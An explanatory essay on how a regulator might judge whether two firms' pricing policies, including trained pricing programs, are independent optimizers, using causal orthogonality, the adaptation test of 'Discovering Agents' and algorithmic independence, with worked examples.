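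Algorithmic independence might be most useful for choosing the factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains that in the algorithmic theory, independent programs play the role that independent noise plays in a statistical model. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) adds each mechanism to the causal graph as a node with no parents. Factors are similar to these nodes, since only constants are strictly before a factor. This suggests that a regulator should compare the two firms' programs before making them separate factors. If the programs share a lot of information, the model probably needs a common source.

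### The adaptation test

Two coins are orthogonal, and the descriptions of how they work are too simple to share much information. They pass both tests, but neither coin is an optimizer. Showing that two systems are optimizers therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems whose policies would change if their actions came to have different effects. For example, a firm will set a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

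To make this precise, they give each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of an agent's decision is its policy. An experimenter changes other mechanisms, gives the agent a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether the policy responds.

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left.

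Two further experiments separate goals from means:

- The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the choice no longer adapts to where the cheese is, then its earlier adaptation was due to its effects.

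Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal. One is that all agents choose optimally after every change, which is a strong assumption for real firms.

By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep working the same way and make a cold room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a machine learning policy as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once it stops changing.

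This causes difficulty for two copies of a trained pricing program. Neither copy passes the adaptation test alone. If the regulator includes the training process, that process adapts, but both copies share it. The copies are therefore either two non-agents or two products of one agent, and either way they are not two independent optimizers. The difficulty goes away if each firm retrains its own copy on its own sales and would train it differently if its own market changed.

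### Adaptation makes policies entangled

Let E be how sensitive the town's customers are to price. Two competent firms in this market will both change their policies when E changes, so E is in the history of both policies and the policies are entangled. The firms will therefore fail the plain test in any model where E can vary. If their policies are orthogonal in such a model, at least one firm is not adapting to its customers.

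The regulator can hold E fixed and check whether the policies are orthogonal given E. This is reasonable, since nobody objects to two firms serving the same customers, but it means the test requires the regulator to choose what to treat as background.

Comparing programs has the same weakness. It assumes that the mechanisms in a causal system are independent, so that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's policy violates this assumption, because the agent fits its policy to the mechanisms that matter to it. So two pricing programs may share information about the customers even if nobody copied anything. Comparing the programs given a description of the market should remove much of this overlap.

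The table shows how each criterion would classify several pairs. These classifications are inferences from the definitions, except for the general ones about frozen policies.

| Pair | Orthogonality | Adaptation test | Algorithmic independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | Orthogonal | Not agents | Independent |
| Two copies of a long program that cannot vary | Orthogonal | Not agents by themselves | Dependent |
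| Two copies of a long program that can vary | Entangled | Agents only together with the process that made them | Dependent |
| Two short rules with separate authors | Orthogonal, if the authors share no factor | Agents only if the rules would change with the market | Independent |
| Two firms that adapt to the same customers | Entangled, perhaps orthogonal given the customers | Two agents | Probably dependent, less so given the market |

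### Agents relative to a description

The adaptation test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model omits an agent's true goal but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as goals. For example, a regulator who records sales but not profits would conclude that a firm wants sales.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. Any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Some further principle, perhaps adaptation, has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, but the paper argues that what counts as adaptation also depends on the frame.

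*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, making adaptation one of three conditions for what it calls functional agency. The other two concern how a system generates actions and how it models their outcomes. The paper treats all three as matters of degree. If that is right, whether two systems are both optimizers is also a matter of degree, unlike whether their policies are orthogonal.

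The premise is still useful, because a regulator can specify the variables and then find out whether each firm changes its price when its customers change. But the answer applies only to that description of the market, just as a finding of orthogonality applies only to a particular choice of factors.

### Do entangled policies rule out independent optimizers?

Ordinary competition can keep two firms' prices from being orthogonal. Suppose each firm's daily sales are 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each chooses its price to maximize its own profit. If both have costs of 10 euros per item, both charge 40 euros at equilibrium. If the second firm's cost rises to 25 euros, it charges 48 euros and the first charges 42. The first firm's cost has not changed and the firms have no agreement, but the second firm's cost is in the history of both prices.

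Representing the firms by their policies removes this connection. Each firm's best reply is to charge (100 + 2 × its own cost + its rival's price) / 4. If the customers' behaviour is fixed, this rule for responding to the rival's price varies only with the firm's own cost, so the two firms' rules are orthogonal if their costs are.

Suppose the first firm must announce its price first and knows how its rival will reply. Its best price is about 42.14 euros if the rival's cost is 10, and 44.29 if that cost is 25. If the first firm knows its rival's cost, it will take that cost into account, so its policy is again entangled with the rival's, even though studying a rival in this way is not collusion.

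Kenton and colleagues analyse a machine learning system in which one agent's policy depends on another's. In this *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts the reward from each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Their procedure finds two agents with different goals. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. If the way actions affect the world changes, the actor's policy changes too, but only because the critic's does. The actor's policy therefore depends on the critic's, though there are still two optimizers. Kenton and colleagues add that a less detailed model of the same system, with only one agent, is also accurate.

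Their procedure can also miscount agents. In one example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly, and both have the same goal. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. It would probably also merge two shops that both maximize the profit of one chain, because they too share a goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) discuss group agency in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, but whether two decision-makers count as one agent is a separate question from whether their policies are orthogonal.

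In another example, one agent can influence its own payoff only through the other agent's policy, and the procedure does not classify the first agent's choice as a decision. This matters for a regulator because a firm might do its rival a favour that brings no direct benefit, hoping for a favour in return. The adaptation test could miss that decision, which may be the best evidence that the firms are cooperating.

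Entanglement therefore doesn't show that two firms are one optimizer, or that they have agreed on anything. Whether it matters depends on which factor they share. A regulator might accept customers' behaviour or a rival's cost as a shared factor, but not a private agreement.

### What each verdict warrants

A positive verdict means that no factor in the model affects both policies. If both policies vary and each firm passes the adaptation test, the regulator can treat the firms as two optimizers that are independent in the respects the model covers, apart from anything the model holds fixed. The adaptation test is needed because two independent coin flips, which optimize nothing, could also get a positive verdict.

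A negative verdict means that at least one factor in the model affects both policies. It also identifies the shared factors, which the regulator can then investigate. But it doesn't show how strong the connection is, or whether it involves copying, a common designer or ordinary competition.

Different changes to the model can overturn each verdict. Suppose the regulator adds a new factor, and the original worlds are those where that factor has its usual value. Any factor that changed a policy in the original worlds still does, so no history loses a factor. A negative verdict reached with nothing held fixed therefore survives, but a positive one may not. For example, two copies of a program become entangled when the program is allowed to vary.

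Splitting a factor into smaller independent ones has the opposite effect. Each policy then depends only on pieces of its old factors, so two histories that had no factor in common before the split have none afterwards. Orthogonal policies therefore stay orthogonal, but policies that were not orthogonal may become so. Suppose the only factor that both firms' policies depend on is "fuel costs", which turns out to consist of two unrelated contracts, one for each firm. Once the model has a factor for each contract, the policies are orthogonal.

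If two optimizers are orthogonal in the model, a regulator should therefore look for common sources that the model leaves out. If they are not orthogonal, the regulator should check whether the factor they share is really a single source.
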